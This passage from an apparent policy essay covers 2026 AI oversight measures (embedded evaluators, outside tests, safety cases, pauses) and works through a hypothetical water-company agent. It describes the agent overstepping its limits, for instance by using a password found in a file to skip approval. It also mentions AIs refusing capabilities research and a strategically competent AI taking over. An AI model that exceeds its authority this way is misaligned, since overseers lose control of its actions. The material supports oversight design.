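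Dai turns this into a plan in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). An AI good enough at strategy might realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous because it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It could then help people achieve a worldwide pause. Dai thinks strategy may be significantly easier to improve than philosophy. Feedback from reality is sparse in both, but it is clearer what good strategy is, and developers can build on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

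He prefers this to a proposal that AIs should decide on their own to refuse research that makes AI more capable. Many people who could refuse such work don't, and AIs may be no better at seeing why they should. Companies could also treat refusal as a fault and train it away.

The main objection is that being better at strategy makes a misaligned AI more dangerous. Dai agrees, calling strategic competence a "double-edged blade" and warning that such an AI could use it to take over more easily. His plan therefore suits only people who are fairly confident that near-human-level AIs are aligned, and the incidents of 2026 make that confidence harder to justify. One way to reduce the risk is to build tools that help groups of people plan, instead of agents that plan for themselves.

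One commenter on Dai's post expects strategic competence to improve anyway as AI becomes more capable. But the commenter thinks nobody will, by default, do the work of making AI advisers' reasoning checkable, so that different people and their advisers can trust it. Checkable reasoning seems a better target than strategic skill alone, because it would be useful even to people who don't know whether their AI is aligned. Another commenter points out that plenty of people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now, but they can't get the world to coordinate. A wise adviser would be most useful to them if it could find an agreement that rivals would accept.

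If none of this works in time, Dai advises pausing or slowing AI development to gain time to work these problems out, the same advice as 12 years earlier.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

#### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

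Anthropic started doing this in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings without approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

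Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to adopt the same approach. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

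Embedded evaluation comes closer than any other measure companies adopted in 2026 to examining judgement as well as capability. Evaluators who investigate incidents can see what agents did when their task conflicted with their limits. If they had access to training, they could also study how such behaviour arises, which METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover. But much of their work concerns the company rather than the AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. A company that passes this check could still release an AI with poor judgement.

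#### Tests, safety cases and audits

Amodei has also called for mandatory tests by outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block models that failed. Most of these tests would measure what a model can do, but tests for loss of control would also have to examine how it behaves. None of the four would show whether an AI can tell a worthwhile project from a pointless one, so an employer considering an AI as a manager would need other evidence.

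A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose, and METR reviewed several of them over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Developers can argue that the AI can't cause serious harm, that people would stop it in time, or that it can be trusted to behave well. If engineering comes first, the claim that the AI can't cause serious harm will fail first. Developers would then have to rely more on evidence about its judgement, or on limits that work even when its judgement is bad.

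Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives outsiders a chance to examine AI's judgement but doesn't ensure that they will. The US government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These reports could be useful evidence about judgement if they describe why an agent acted as well as what it did.

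#### Pauses

A pause only gives people time to examine a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a highly capable model, because of its conduct. People would have to make such decisions often if engineering came first.

Elon Musk suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public even if research didn't slow down. That wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

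Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent that time on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit the speed of AI progress to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

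Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes, without argument, that AI turns out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Both positions may be partly right at different times, since careful operation could be enough only while people can still recognise an AI's bad decisions.

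### Deciding what one agent may do

Suppose the water company has an agent that writes better pump software than its staff but is unreliable about the limits of its authority. In 400 trial jobs it exceeded them six times, for instance by using a password it found in a file to avoid waiting for approval. That is a breach rate of 1.5%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Some permissions are easy to decide. The agent can read the software, edit a copy and test it on simulated pumps, because its mistakes there do no lasting harm. It should have no access to the chlorine controls, because an error could poison people, and no saving in staff time would justify that risk.

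The difficult decision is whether the agent may install its changes on working pumps. Each installation saves $200 of staff time. If an engineer must approve it first, the saving falls to $150, but the engineer catches nine breaches in ten. A breach costs $200,000 if the agent can change all the pumps at once and $20,000 if it can change only one. The expected loss per job is the rate of uncaught breaches multiplied by the cost of a breach.

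| Permission | Saving per job | Uncaught breaches | Expected loss per job | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pumps, no approval | $200 | 1.5% | $3,000 | −$2,800 |
| All pumps, with approval | $150 | 0.15% | $300 | −$150 |
| One pump, with approval | $150 | 0.15% | $30 | $120 |

Only the last permission is worth giving. The agent's engineering skill hardly affects this result. A more skilled agent with the same breach rate would be no safer and might do more damage.

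#### What evidence would justify more

The company could stop requiring approval for changes to one pump if that gave a net benefit above $120. With a breach rate of r, this means

200 − 20,000r > 120

so r must be below 0.4%. By the earlier rule that n trials without a breach show a rate below about 3/n, the company needs about 750 independent jobs with no breach. If there is one breach, it needs about 1,200. To let the agent change all the pumps without approval for the same benefit, it would need about 7,500 jobs with no breach.

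Ordinary jobs may be poor evidence, however, because in most of them the agent gains nothing by exceeding its authority. If it would gain something in one job in 50, then 750 jobs include only 15 real tests. Finding no breaches in those 15 is consistent with a breach rate as high as 18% in jobs of that kind. The company should therefore create trials in which the agent can't do the job within its authority, approval is slow, or other agents have already broken the rules.

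For each breach, the company should find out whether the agent recognised the limit. Clearer instructions may solve the problem if the agent misunderstood them, but probably won't if it understood them and went ahead anyway. In that case, the company should reduce the agent's permissions until it knows why. The company should also count unnecessary requests for approval, since an agent that asks before every step never exceeds its authority but saves no time.

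Even an agent that always keeps to its limits might not notice that firefighters need water pressure at night. Before letting the agent decide which changes are worth making, the company would need to run different trials, in which the specification has a hidden flaw and the agent gets credit for pointing it out before starting work. The staff should make those decisions until the agent points out such flaws at least as reliably as they do. When the developer releases a new version, the company should go back to the narrow permissions and repeat the trials, because training that improves an agent's engineering can also change its behavior.
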